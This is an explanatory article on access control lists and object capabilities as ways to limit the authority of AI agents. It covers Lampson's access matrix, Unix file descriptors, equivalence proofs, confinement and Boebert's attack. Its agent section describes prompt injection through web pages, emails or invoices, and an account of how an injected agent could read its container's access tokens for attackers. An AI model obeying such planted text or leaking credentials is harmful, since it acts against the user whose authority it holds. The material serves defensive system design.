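# Capabilities and access control lists as models for the authority of AI agents

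## What are access control lists and capabilities?

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides whether a program may take an action, such as reading a file, sending a message or charging an account. An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource and records who may use it and how, so the system checks who is asking. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one resource, and holding it is enough to be allowed to use that resource. Mainstream operating systems and online services mostly use ACLs. Capabilities have a long history in research systems but have been used less in products.

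AI agents have made the choice between access control lists and capabilities a practical question again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. An agent that reads someone's files and sends mail needs rights to do both, and somebody has to decide which rights it gets and in what form.

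### The access matrix

The subject is the active party in a request, such as a running program or one run of an agent. The resource is what the subject is trying to use. Systems built around accounts also have principals, the identities to which they assign rights. A principal may be a person's user account or a service account set up for a piece of software. When Dana starts a word processor, the running program is the subject and Dana is the principal. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the "unit of accountability" in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In this example, the system's records will attribute the word processor's actions to Dana.

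The standard picture of who may do what comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. He drew a table with a row for each subject (his word was "domain") and a column for each resource ("object"), and wrote the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use a small example with three users and three Unix files:

| | `/etc/passwd` | `/u/markm/foo` | `/etc/motd` |
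|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Real systems store the table by column or by row, because most cells of the full table would be empty and a public file would need an entry for every subject on the machine. Each column is an ACL, which lists the subjects that can access one resource and what each can do with it. The ACL for `/etc/motd`, for example, contains the entries "Bob: read" and "Carol: read". Each row lists what one subject can reach, so Alice's would be "read `/etc/passwd`, write `/u/markm/foo`". Lampson calls an entry in such a row a capability and the whole row a C-list.

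Described this way, ACLs and capabilities look like the same facts organized differently, and whether they are equivalent has long been disputed. The table doesn't show how access can change. Lampson did give rules for changing its cells. For example, the owner of a file can grant access to others, and a "copy flag" on a right means the holder may pass it on. Miller and colleagues observe that people mostly remember and teach the table without the rules.

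An ACL is only as reliable as the identity the system checks against it. Lampson describes an idealised system whose processes communicate only by messages. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, because the system puts the sender's number at the front. The sender cannot alter that number. The recipient then checks whether 6389 is among the numbers it is programmed to serve. Unlike a password, the number doesn't need to be secret, because no other process can send as 6389. Similarly, when a program makes a request under an ACL, the program supplies the name of the resource and the system supplies the identity.

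### A reference that names and authorises

The holder of a capability keeps the proof of its own authority, so the system must prevent holders from forging that proof. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object named in it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) defines it as a single thing that both designates a resource (identifies which one is meant) and authorises some kind of access to it. A read capability and a write capability for the same file are therefore different.

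A capability in the stricter sense is a reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it, so its holder makes only one choice. Miller and colleagues point out that the popular comparison with door keys is therefore slightly wrong, because someone with a key ring chooses the key and the door separately.

A file path is not a capability. Anyone can type any path, so a path can designate a file but cannot by itself authorise access to it. A C++ pointer is not a capability either, because a programmer can convert an arbitrary integer into a pointer and so refer to any address in memory. Java does not allow that conversion, and its object references are unforgeable.

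Hardware can provide the same guarantee. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, describes a machine in which every word of memory has a tag bit. The processor's protection registers, which determine what memory a program can reach, accept only words whose tag is on. One special instruction copies a register back to memory with the tag on, and every other store instruction switches the tag off. A program on this machine can therefore copy capabilities but cannot create new ones by arithmetic.

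The same worked example shows how a system converts a user's identity into references. A user types the name "Doe" and a password. A supervisor program checks them against its table of users, loads a capability for Doe's catalogue of files, destroys its own capability for the user table, and starts a program in Doe's catalogue. From then on the machine does not use the name "Doe", and the running program gets its access through the catalogue instead.

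*Early Capability Architectures* dates the word "capability" to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in the design of a hypothetical supervisor for a computer running many programs at once. Some earlier machines, including ones from Burroughs, had capability-like addressing.

### Opening a file and holding it open

Unix and its descendants contain something close to both designs. To read a file, a program calls `open()` with the file's path and the kind of access it needs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the account running the program has permission for that access. If not, the call fails with the error `EACCES`. Otherwise, it returns a file descriptor, which the Linux manual's *open(2)* describes as a small, non-negative integer that indexes the process's table of open files.

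After that, the program reads and writes using the number instead of the path. If somebody deletes the path or points it at a different file, the descriptor still refers to the file the program opened. The number alone doesn't give another process access to the file, because descriptor 3 in that process is an entry in a different table. But a process can pass the open file to another process. Child processes inherit their parent's descriptors, and a process can also send a descriptor over a local socket, a communication channel between programs on the same machine.

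Lampson had already described opening a file as a hybrid of the two models in 1971, since the system checks an identity once and then issues a capability for later accesses. A program can pass on a true object capability only through references it already holds. Miller and colleagues argue that Unix file descriptors fall just short of this standard because an ACL controls who can use the socket that carries them.

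The difference matters most when the program opening a file is not fully trustworthy. Habitat Chronicles uses Microsoft Word as an example. When the user picks a document in a dialog box, the operating system gives Word the document's path as a string, and Word passes a path back to the system to open the file. Word could pass back the path of any other file, and the system would check only whether the user has permission to open it. The dialog could instead open the document itself and give Word the open handle, without changing what the user clicks. If Word started with no other access, a malicious version could then ruin that document, but it could not delete the user's other files or send anything over the network.

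Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, as Word does in the usual arrangement. A program that calls `open()` names a file but presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. By contrast, a program that writes through a file descriptor selects the right it is using when it chooses the descriptor.

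### Other things called capabilities

In writing about AI, "capability" nearly always means a skill, such as mathematics or programming. Software engineers similarly use the word for the functions a system offers. Neither meaning involves permission, so a highly skilled model may hold no capabilities in the sense used here.

Linux confusingly uses the word "capabilities" in a different sense, for flags on a process that each grant one of the system administrator's powers. For instance, `CAP_CHOWN` allows a process to change the ownership of any file on the machine. Such a flag does not designate a particular file, the set of flags is fixed, and a process does not choose which flag to use when it acts. Miller and colleagues consider the resemblance to capability systems weak.

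Developer tools also use the word "capabilities" for optional features. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that offers a toolkit for agents, uses it in its documentation for components that developers install to add things like scheduling or shared state. In tool protocols, the capabilities that a client and a server announce are the features they support. Listing a capability in this sense means that a function exists, but doesn't give anyone access to a particular file or mailbox.

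### The parts of an agent

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or send an email itself. The software around it, called the harness, does this. The harness calls the model, finds a proposed tool call in the output (such as "read this file"), runs the call and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The tool boundary is the point where the harness checks a proposed call and carries it out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, lists two more parts: a sandbox, where the model can run code and edit files, and a session, which is a log of everything that has happened.

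For access control, it is sensible to treat the model as an untrusted planner, mainly because of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads steers it towards an attacker's goal. A web page, an email or an invoice can carry such text, which reaches the model in the same stream as the user's instructions. Any tool call the model proposes might therefore originate with an attacker, so the checks have to be in ordinary software, at the tool boundary or beyond it.

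Where the credentials are stored matters just as much. Anthropic's engineers first put all the parts of the system in one container, an isolated environment for running software, so code written by the company's model, Claude, ran alongside the access tokens. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and the attacker could use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* calls this layout common. The engineers responded by moving the tokens out of the container's reach. They objected to the obvious remedy, narrowing the tokens' permissions, because it relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with a limited token.

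Two methods let the agent use repositories and other tools without handling their tokens. For code repositories, the set-up procedure uses each repository's token to make the local copy and configure its connection to the original, so the agent can then fetch and submit changes. For other tools, a vault holds the tokens, and a proxy fetches the right one and makes the call for the agent. The repository connection is quite close to a capability, since it identifies one repository and grants the right to use it. The vault protects the tokens from theft but does not by itself limit what a misled agent can ask the proxy to do with them.

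An identity and a reference enter this machinery at different places. In an identity-based design the model writes the name of a resource, such as a path or an email address, the harness or proxy attaches a credential that establishes who is asking, and the service consults its list. Booth and colleagues propose to work along these lines. Their plan is to use OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that let software act at a service, to base access decisions on the agent's identity, and to link that identity to the user on whose behalf the agent acts. The project is still at the consultation stage: NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of the comments received and invites more. (The centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI".)

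In a reference-based design, the harness keeps a table of references for each run, much as the kernel keeps a table of open files for each process. To use a reference, the model writes the label of its entry. If the table has no entry with that label, the label has no effect, however persuasive the text that led the model to write it.

### Dana's invoices

Suppose that Dana, who runs a small business, wants an agent to read the invoices in one folder and email a summary to one accountant. Dana could give the agent its rights in any of these forms:

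| How the agent runs | What it can read | Whom it can email | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Dana | Every file and message Dana can open | Anyone, in Dana's name | A path and an address |
| Under its own service account | Whatever lists the account: the invoice folder, and anything added for other jobs | Usually anyone, in the account's name | A path and an address |
| With two references | The invoices in the folder | The accountant | A choice of reference, and the text of the summary |

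Running the agent under Dana's login is appealing largely because it takes no preparation. The agent can do the job, but it can also read the payroll, delete the contracts and write to customers. All of this authority is ambient, because the harness attaches Dana's login to every call, regardless of the call's purpose.

Giving the agent a service account is an improvement, because an administrator can add the account to the invoice folder's list with read access only, and the logs will distinguish the agent's actions from Dana's. Limiting mail is harder, because permission to send ordinarily covers sending to anybody, and restricting the recipients takes a separate rule. The account also keeps its permissions between tasks, so if the same account is used to reconcile the payroll on Fridays, the agent can read the payroll during Monday's invoice run. Dana could ask for a new account for each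 run, but somebody would have to create the accounts and keep the lists up to date.

In the remaining set-up, Dana picks the folder and the accountant, and the harness turns those choices into references. The folder reference allows only reading. The mail reference accepts a subject line and a body, and ordinary code fills in the accountant's address, so the model has no address field to write in. The agent cannot reach the payroll because it has no reference that leads there, not because a list forbids it.

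The references narrow the model's authority, but not necessarily that of the software beneath it. If the mail service recognises only accounts, the harness still logs in as Dana to send the summary, and a flaw in the harness would expose all of Dana's mail. Even with the references, the agent can get the totals wrong, or copy into the summary details that the accountant should not see. The references determine only where the agent can read and where its messages can go. The three set-ups differ most on this when an invoice contains instructions from somebody other than Dana.

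## Are the two models equivalent?

The case for equivalence is that ACLs and capability lists store the same access matrix, ACLs by column and capability lists by row. If the list on Dana's invoice folder has the entry "invoice agent: read", a designer could move that right to a list belonging to the agent, as "invoice folder: read". A checker that used either list would allow and deny the same requests. A simple program could convert all the ACLs in a system into capability lists and back without losing anything.

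Specialists have found the claim that the two models are equivalent persuasive. Miller and colleagues, who call it the "Equivalence Myth", cite the security researcher David Wagner, who agreed to go on record that he had believed it until one of them convinced him otherwise.

"Capability Myths Demolished" accepts that an access matrix can represent both ACL systems and capability systems, but denies that this makes them equivalent. The two kinds of system update the matrix by different rules, and the matrix does not show those rules.

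The rules for changing rights can matter a great deal. Tripunitara and Li's *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, first published in 2004, compares two schemes that both store an access matrix. Graham and Denning's scheme lets rights move only in certain fixed ways, while the scheme of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (HRU) lets the designer write arbitrary commands. A program can quickly work out whether a given right could ever reach a given subject under Graham and Denning's rules, but no algorithm can do so in every case under HRU.

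### Alice gives Bob a file

Suppose Alice wants Bob to be able to read a file. Under either model, the matrix ends up with "read" in the cell for Bob and the file. The models differ in what Alice needs beforehand and in what Bob can do afterward.

In an ACL system, the usual rule is that if "own" is in the cell for Alice and the file, Alice may enter "read" in the cell for Bob and the file. Alice therefore has to own the file or have permission to edit its list, and has to know the system's name for Bob, but doesn't need a way to contact Bob. Bob still has to learn the file's name from somewhere, and the new entry doesn't record what the access is for. Bob can't add a third person, Ted, to the list, but could read the file and send Ted a copy.

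In an object-capability system, Alice can give Bob access to a file without owning it. Alice needs a reference to the file and a reference to Bob, and sends Bob the file reference in a message. In Miller and colleagues' example, Bob is a printer and the message is a request to print, so the same message carries the request and the permission it requires. Bob can then pass the file reference on to Ted, but only if Bob holds a reference to Ted. If no chain of references connects Alice to Ted, Alice's reference to the file can't reach Ted, and capability systems rely on this to confine programs.

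So the same cell can change differently in the two systems. In the ACL system, Bob cannot grant access to Ted, but Alice can grant it to a stranger. In the object-capability system, Bob can pass the file to an acquaintance, but Alice cannot pass it to anyone she cannot reach.

### Four models and seven properties

People disagree partly because they use "capability" for at least three models. Miller and colleagues distinguish these models from one another and from the ACL model, which they call "ACLs as columns".

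In the "capabilities as rows" model, a subject's list of capabilities is its row in the access matrix, and there are no particular rules for changing that list. In the "capabilities as keys" model, capabilities are like door keys, and Alice can give a copy of any key to anyone. In the "object capabilities" model, capabilities are references that Alice can pass only to objects she already has references to.

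Seven properties separate the four models:

| Property | ACLs as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Designating a resource always conveys the right to use it | no (impossible) | unspecified (possible) | no | yes |
| B. Subjects can create new subjects | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| C. The power to change rights is grouped by subject | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
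| D. A subject must select the right it is using | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Resources can also be subjects | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. Passing a right to someone requires access to them | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| G. New resources can be created | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Property A implies property D. Every request must designate a resource, so if designating a resource always conveys the right to it, every request involves choosing a right. D does not imply A. Physical keys, for example, satisfy D because a person with several must choose which one to use, but they don't satisfy A because the person can point at a door without having its key.

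Property E lets one object mediate access to another, which makes revocation by forwarders possible, and property F makes confinement possible. The key model has neither property. Miller and colleagues think this is why so many people believe that capabilities can be neither revoked nor confined, which is true of keys. All four models have property G, whose purpose is to exclude Linux-style flags that cover a fixed set of powers.

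Only property A is marked "impossible". An ACL contains references from the resource to the subjects allowed to use it. To refer to the resource, a subject needs a reference in the other direction, such as a file path, which carries no rights. If naming the file were enough to open it, the ACL would not restrict access.

For properties B and C, the "no" describes the ACL systems built by 2003. Whoever edits an ACL has to know which subjects exist and what they are called, which is hard if subjects appear and vanish all the time. Designers therefore put stable names in the lists, such as user accounts, which usually only an administrator can create. Miller and colleagues knew of no ACL implementation that treated each running process as a separate subject. Lampson allowed for this in 1971, but thought access would more likely be given to a person, a group or perhaps a program, because unique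 process names are inconvenient to remember. For property C, in every ACL system Miller and colleagues knew, the right to edit permissions was attached to the resource, and somebody who could change one entry could generally change the whole list.

The table gives only limited support to the claim that ACLs differ from capabilities as rows. Those two columns differ on three properties. ACLs cannot have property A, while capabilities as rows can but need not, and the other two differences are only matters of usual practice. The large differences are between ACLs and object capabilities. The refutation of equivalence therefore depends on the view that "capability" properly means an object capability. "Capability Myths Demolished" defends this view by pointing out that all the major capability systems known to its authors are built this way, from Dennis and Van Horn's design to the operating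 systems KeyKOS and EROS. That is a good reason to judge capability systems by the object model, but it doesn't answer someone who was only talking about the rows of a table.

People can still easily choose "capabilities" without settling which model they mean. In *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list discussion from March, Karp (2026) describes a standards subcommittee that is writing a specification for delegating permissions to, by and between AI agents. The group has decided on capabilities, and Karp expects it to pick zcaps, which are signed certificates. In reply, Miller still uses the four models, would add a fifth, and groups zcaps with SPKI, an older certificate scheme. In the 2003 paper, SPKI is the real-world example of capabilities as keys, because a holder can give a copy of a certificate to anyone. If holders can pass on zcaps as freely, arguments that depend on property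 F do not apply to them.

### An identity for every run

Agents give designers a reason to revisit property B. A harness could create a new principal for each run, such as `invoice-run-0412`, and delete it when the run ends. The ACL model doesn't prevent this. To have property B in full, a run would also need to be able to create a principal for any helper it starts, which software can do.

The first drawback is the number of list entries. If a business starts 300 runs a day and each run uses ten resources with separate lists, the harness has to add 3,000 entries a day and remove 3,000. Granting access to whole folders or groups would require fewer entries but give each run more access than it needs.

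The lack of property C causes a more serious problem. To add a run to a list, the harness needs permission to edit that list, which generally means it could also add a stranger or remove Dana. Within the run, to let a helper read one invoice, the agent must either have permission to edit the invoice's list, which is risky because a prompt injection can steer the agent, or ask a trusted service to make the change. An agent that holds a reference to the invoice can instead pass that reference to the helper.

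A designer could avoid the edits by writing each run's rights into a signed token that the run presents, so that services read the token instead of a list. This may well be sensible, but it stores the rights with the subject, so the system no longer uses ACLs for those decisions.

Per-run identities also lack properties A and D. The harness attaches the run's identity to every call, so a run that may read invoices and write to the ledger uses both rights without selecting either. But the run has much less ambient authority than it would with Dana's whole account. Miller and colleagues rate least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its task needs, as "infeasible" under ACLs, because it requires properties B and G and ACLs lack B. Automated per-run identities would remove that particular obstacle, but they would require a powerful service that edits the lists.

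### Strong and weak simulation

The best argument for equivalence directly addresses how access control systems change. In 2001 Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell modelled these systems as state machines and asked which ones could imitate others. Kissel goes through the central comparison in a set of course slides, *Access Controls and Trust Management*.

The state of the ACL system is a function *A* that takes a resource *o* and a right *r* and returns the set of subjects that have that right to the resource. Subject *s* gets access if *s* ∈ *A*(*o*, *r*). The state of the capability system is a function *C* that takes a subject *s* and returns a set of resource-and-right pairs, and *s* gets access if (*o*, *r*) ∈ *C*(*s*). The ACL system has the actions Create, Delete, Allow and Revoke, and the capability system has Create, Delete, Grant and Revoke.

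Either model can be translated into the other by swapping Allow and Grant and keeping the rest the same. When Alice gives Bob read access to the file, Allow(Bob, file, read) adds Bob to the set *A*(file, read), while Grant(Bob, file, read) adds the pair (file, read) to the set *C*(Bob). Both systems then permit the same access, and every possible next action in one has a counterpart in the other.

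Chander and colleagues call a simulation strong if the imitating system takes one step for each step of the original. A weak simulation may take several, up to a constant fixed in advance. Garrison and Lee (2015) point out in *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations* that the translation of an action also cannot depend on the current state, so it cannot, for example, run one command for each existing user.

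By this standard, ACLs and capabilities modeled as rows of the access matrix strongly simulate each other. The result covers systems that change, so the objection that the matrix is static does not refute it.

The 2001 comparison did find that ACLs cannot simulate trust management, even weakly. In trust management, a requester presents credentials that together prove a right to access, often through a chain of delegations. Suppose a manager has access and delegates it to forty employees. Under trust management, deleting the manager's entry breaks all forty chains in one step, but an ACL system must also delete each employee's entry. The number of deletions grows with the number of employees, so no fixed limit is large enough for every case.

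Miller and colleagues object that the comparison left out object capabilities. Its two capability models were capabilities as rows and a model that went by several names, including "capabilities as references". The second model's Pass action let any subject give a capability to any other subject, so it lacked property F and was really the key model. The omission also affects the ranking, because a single forwarder in an object-capability system can cut off everyone who received access through it, much as deleting the manager's entry does.

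In the version of the proof that Kissel teaches, the grant operation also omits the subject making the grant. It takes only a recipient, a resource and a right, so the proof does not compare whether Alice or Bob may make the grant, or whether they can reach the recipient.

Mitchell later worked on object capabilities directly. In *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, Stefan and Mitchell used an automated verification tool to check whether common ways of combining these capabilities are secure. They rediscovered known vulnerabilities, and designed and verified replacement patterns. They did not revisit the comparison with ACLs.

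### Comparing what can happen later

Tripunitara and Li object more broadly to simulations of this kind, which are meant to show whether an implementation of one scheme can be used to implement another. With no limits, this is always possible, because the program in between can implement the second scheme by itself, without using the first.

Limiting that program's memory rules out the trivial case, but the results are still strange. Other researchers had simulated ATAM, an elaborate matrix scheme, in role-based access control (RBAC), where users get permissions through their roles. Tripunitara and Li then simulated RBAC in one of the most basic schemes, in which only a file's owner can grant rights to it and ownership never changes. Together, these simulations make the basic scheme as expressive as ATAM. Tripunitara and Li conclude that this method would probably show nearly all access control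 models to be equally expressive.

Limiting the number of steps, as Chander and colleagues did, separates the models, but Tripunitara and Li think the limit is hard to justify. Giving someone a role is one step in RBAC but may require hundreds of changes to a matrix. The limit counts only these updates and leaves out the work of checking access, which takes a single lookup in the matrix but a search through roles in RBAC.

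They propose comparing schemes by the questions that people ask about security, such as whether Bob could ever get write access to a file. In their theory, a scheme consists of states, yes-or-no queries about a state, and rules for moving between states. A mapping σ from scheme *X* to scheme *Y* translates each starting state of *X*, together with its rules, into a starting state and rules of *Y*. It also translates each query *q* into a query σ(*q*). Two states match if every *q* has the same answer in the first as σ(*q*) has in the second. The mapping is a state-matching reduction if it meets two conditions:

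1. For every state that *X* can reach, *Y* can reach a matching state.
2. For every state that *Y* can reach, *X* can reach a matching state.

Tripunitara and Li prove that these are exactly the mappings that preserve the answer to every question about whether some combination of queries could ever become true or will always stay true. One of their examples is a policy that Bob should never have write access to a certain file while Alice has an account.

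There is no state-matching reduction from RT[ ], a fairly simple trust-management scheme, to HRU, even though HRU can simulate any computer and people generally took it to be very expressive. The proof uses an empty role, *n* people, and one yes-or-no query per person: does the role have no members other than that person? While the role is empty, all *n* answers are yes. RT[ ] can add one of these people to the role in a single step, which leaves only that person's answer as yes. An HRU command can change only a limited number of cells, so for a large enough *n* HRU must pass through a state where some answers are no and at least two are still yes. RT[ ] has no such state, so condition 2 fails.

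The mapping between ACLs and capabilities as rows passes the test if the queries are only about who can access what, because it matches the states and actions of the two models one-to-one. Tripunitara and Li did not apply the test to object capabilities, but a small example shows the difficulty. Suppose Alice holds references to a file and to Bob, and no references connect Ted with anyone. Bob can gain access to the file, but Ted never can. Now suppose we translate this into an ordinary ACL system in which all three have accounts. If the file has an owner, the owner can add Ted to the list, which violates condition 2. If it has no owner, nobody can add Bob, which violates condition 1.

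A designer could avoid this with an unusual rule that lets Alice add to a list only people she already has a right to contact. The matrix can hold the information needed to enforce this rule. The resulting system would store rights in ACLs and pass them on like an object-capability system, but few people would recognise it as an ACL system.

Garrison and Lee broke the existing definitions of simulation down into separate properties. They show that whether the models count as equivalent depends heavily on the definition used, which they say has led to apparent contradictions between published results. Both of Chander and colleagues' definitions require only condition 1, while state-matching reductions require both conditions. When both hold, users can safely have direct access to the underlying system's commands, because those commands cannot lead to a state that the original system would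 not allow.

Garrison and Lee's list also includes actor preservation, a property that Chander and colleagues' definitions do not require. In its strict form, whatever a user does in the original system, the same user must be able to do in the imitation. An ordinary ACL system does not meet this requirement in the story of Alice and Bob, because the file's owner has to act for the system to imitate Bob passing the file to Ted.

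Changing rights also cause trouble when engineers use capabilities to implement an access control policy. In *On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control*, Chaudhuri (2008) formally analysed a state-of-the-art capability design of the kind used in distributed storage. Engineers often justify such designs informally. Chaudhuri found several subtle problems that could make the design incorrect, even though the policy was simple.

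### Where the claim holds

The two models are equivalent as ways of recording rights. A system that only has to decide whether a request is allowed now can store its access matrix by column, as access control lists, or by row, as capabilities. This remains true as rights change, provided that it doesn't matter who changes them or how programs refer to the things they use.

ACL systems and object-capability systems, as people normally build them, are not equivalent. If Dana's agent has a reference to one invoice and starts a helper, it can give the helper access to only that invoice without involving anyone else. Under ACLs, someone who controls the invoice's access list has to add the helper first, and the name the agent then passes to the helper carries no rights. Giving each run its own identity and automating edits to the list could make the two systems much more alike, but the name would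 still carry no rights, because ACL systems separate names from rights by design.

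## How does holding a reference limit what a program can do?

The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. To open them, `cp` needs access to all of the user's files, because the user could have named any of them. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the same copy, but the shell opens both files and gives `cat` two file descriptors. As Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained*, `cat` also runs with all the user's access on today's systems, but unlike `cp`, it doesn't need that access.

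A system could therefore run `cat` with just the two descriptors. This would limit `cat` only if it couldn't get more references, so object-capability systems have strict rules about how a program gets one.

### Four ways to acquire a reference

In the object-capability model, running programs, files and mail connections are all objects. An object can affect another only by sending it a message, and it can send messages only along references it holds. An object, say Bob, can acquire a reference in four ways:

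1. Initial conditions: Bob had the reference when the system started.
2. Creation: Bob made the object. The creator of an object receives the only reference to it.
3. Endowment: Bob's own creator supplied the reference when making Bob.
4. Introduction: another object sent Bob the reference in a message. To introduce Bob to Carol, Alice must already hold references to both.

These rules keep unconnected groups of objects apart, a property Miller and Shapiro describe as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose Alice, Bob and the invoice folder form one group, Ted and the payroll form another, and no reference runs between the groups in either direction. A new object joins its creator's group, and its first references come from its creator, so they can't lead outside the group. An introduction adds a connection, but all three objects involved were already in the same group. Since no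 single step can join the two groups, no series of steps can.

The argument applies only inside the system. If each group has its own network connection, the groups can exchange messages through an outside server. A programming language can also break the rules even if its references are unforgeable, as Java's are. Miller and Shapiro exclude Java from the model because two objects with no path of references between them can communicate through a static variable, a single shared value that both can change.

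The rules don't apply to plain data. Any object can have the number 3, or any other number it can work out, without receiving it from anyone, even if that number is somebody's private key.

Because references spread only along existing connections, software can work out where they might end up. The take-grant model, a classic description of capability systems, represents them as a graph with a few rules for adding and removing arrows. An algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a given right could ever reach a given subject. In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone adapt this model to seL4, a small operating system kernel, and give a machine-checked proof that the kernel can isolate a group of programs so that authority neither enters nor leaves. Creating an object in seL4 requires a capability for unused memory,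 so an isolated group can't acquire more memory either.

### Making a weaker reference

An object that holds a reference can make a weaker version to give away, which is called attenuation. Murray, in *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, gives the example of Alice, an architect, who uses a file to send blueprints to Bob, a builder. If Alice gives Bob the file itself, Bob can overwrite the blueprints. Alice can give Bob a read-only wrapper instead:

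```
make_read_only(file):
    return new object with
        read():
            return file.read()
```

Alice creates the wrapper with a reference to the file, then gives Bob a reference to the wrapper. The wrapper has no `write` operation, so Bob's attempts to write fail. Bob can't extract the file from the wrapper, because objects can't access one another's internals. Bob could wrap the wrapper before passing it on, for example to show a subcontractor only one page. The mail reference in Dana's invoice example also points to a wrapper, which has no field for an address.

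To protect the files in a folder, a read-only wrapper around the folder must also make the files it returns read-only. If its `open` operation returns ordinary files, the wrapper's holder can't add or delete files but can rewrite every file in the folder. EROS, a capability operating system, handles this with what *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) calls "weak" capabilities. Anything a program fetches through a weak capability is itself read-only and weak. The kernel can enforce this only for objects it implements itself, because it can't determine which operations of an ordinary program count as reading.

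For other objects, programmers can use a membrane, a wrapper that also wraps every reference passing through it in either direction. Incoming references need wrapping too because if a client passed in an unwrapped reference to itself, the object behind the membrane could use it to send the client a direct reference to the object, bypassing the membrane.

### Running a program that cannot leak

In 1973 Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program won't send the data to anyone. Miller and Shapiro compare it to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. The calculator might get the sums wrong, but you can see that it has no wires that could carry your numbers to anyone else.

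In the software version, Max writes a calculator program and Cassie wants to use it. Max puts the code in a factory, an object that contains only the program's text. When Cassie asks the factory for a calculator, it makes one from Max's code, and the calculator holds only the references Cassie gives it. Cassie also needs proof that the object is a genuine factory and not something Max has connected to the outside, so the system marks genuine factories in a way that Max can't imitate.

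This works only if Max supplies code. If Max offers a calculator that is already running, Cassie can't tell what it is connected to. Similarly, Dana could confine a program that summarises invoices on a machine Dana controls, but not a vendor's web service that does the same job.

In EROS, a system program called the constructor checks for confinement before it starts a new process. It examines the capabilities the process would begin with and can tell whoever requested the process whether it would be able to write to anyone else. Shapiro's mailing-list message *Re: confinement with endogenous verification* (2005) explains that the EROS shell always makes this check, while most other programs do not. One check can cover a whole program and everything it starts, and nearly all EROS programs are confined.

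Confinement of this kind doesn't stop covert channels, in which one program signals to another through a side effect such as how busy the processor is. A program can leak data this way but can't transfer a capability. In an exchange with Brunswick (2005), Shapiro noted that a program could still use its capability on behalf of someone at the other end of a covert channel, but that this access would end when the program did.

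### Boebert's attack

In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a machine relying only on capabilities could not enforce the usual rules for classified information. Miller and colleagues found that later researchers cited the argument as proof that capability systems can't confine anything.

There are two rules. A subject may read only what is at or below its own clearance level, and may write only at or above that level. The second rule, known as the *-property (pronounced "star property"), stops a subject with high clearance from copying secrets to where others can read them. Boebert imagined a subject at each level, whom Miller and colleagues call Alice (low) and Bob (high), and two segments of memory, Low and High. Following the rules, the system gives Alice capabilities to read Low and to write to both segments. Bob gets capabilities to read both segments and to write to High. The attack goes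 as follows:

1. Alice writes its capability for writing to Low into the Low segment.
2. Bob reads the Low segment, as the rules allow, and so obtains that capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from High.
4. Bob uses the new capability to write the secret into Low, where Alice can read it.

The system followed the rules when it handed out the capabilities, and Alice and Bob used only capabilities they held, but the secret leaked.

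The argument assumes that a capability can go anywhere that data can. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems distinguish between reading data and reading capabilities, and likewise for writing. Such a system can allow capabilities to move within a level but not between levels:

| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (low) | Read and write both data and capabilities | Write data only |
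| Bob (high) | Read data only | Read and write both data and capabilities |

Alice can still store the capability in Low, but Bob can only read data from there, so the attack fails at step 2.

Shapiro and Weber formally verified the EROS confinement mechanism in 2000. According to Miller and colleagues, the result applies to any capability system that controls the transfer of data and capabilities independently, and every such system can enforce both confinement and the *-property. The proof covered the mechanism but not the EROS code, and Shapiro wrote in 2004 that nobody would verify the implementation. A year later, he reported that the code had matched the formal model in a fairly serious effort at model checking, an automated search for violations, but accepted that the code could still contain bugs.

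*seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, extends a proof about the spread of authority to the C code of the seL4 kernel. In seL4, a program that can send messages through a channel needs an additional right, called Grant, to send capabilities through it. The proof shows that authority can't spread beyond a policy set in advance, as long as the policy meets certain conditions. One strict condition is that if a channel with the Grant right connects two components, the policy must treat each as having complete control over the other.

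### What trusted intermediaries add

Alice and Bob may still need to communicate. Miller and Shapiro solve Boebert's problem a second way, with an intermediary they call a data diode, which has two ends that share one value:

```
value = 0

writer:  write(n):  if n is an integer, value = n
reader:  read():    return value
```

Alice gets the writer and Bob gets the reader. Numbers can go from Alice to Bob but not back, and capabilities can't go in either direction. Alice can't even read back a number it has just written.

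The references connect Alice to the diode's writer, Bob to its reader, and both the writer and reader to the shared value. If the diode's code could do anything, Alice might send a capability to the writer and Bob might receive it from the reader. From the references alone, we can therefore conclude only that Bob might get the capability, and we have to read the diode's code to see that he can't.

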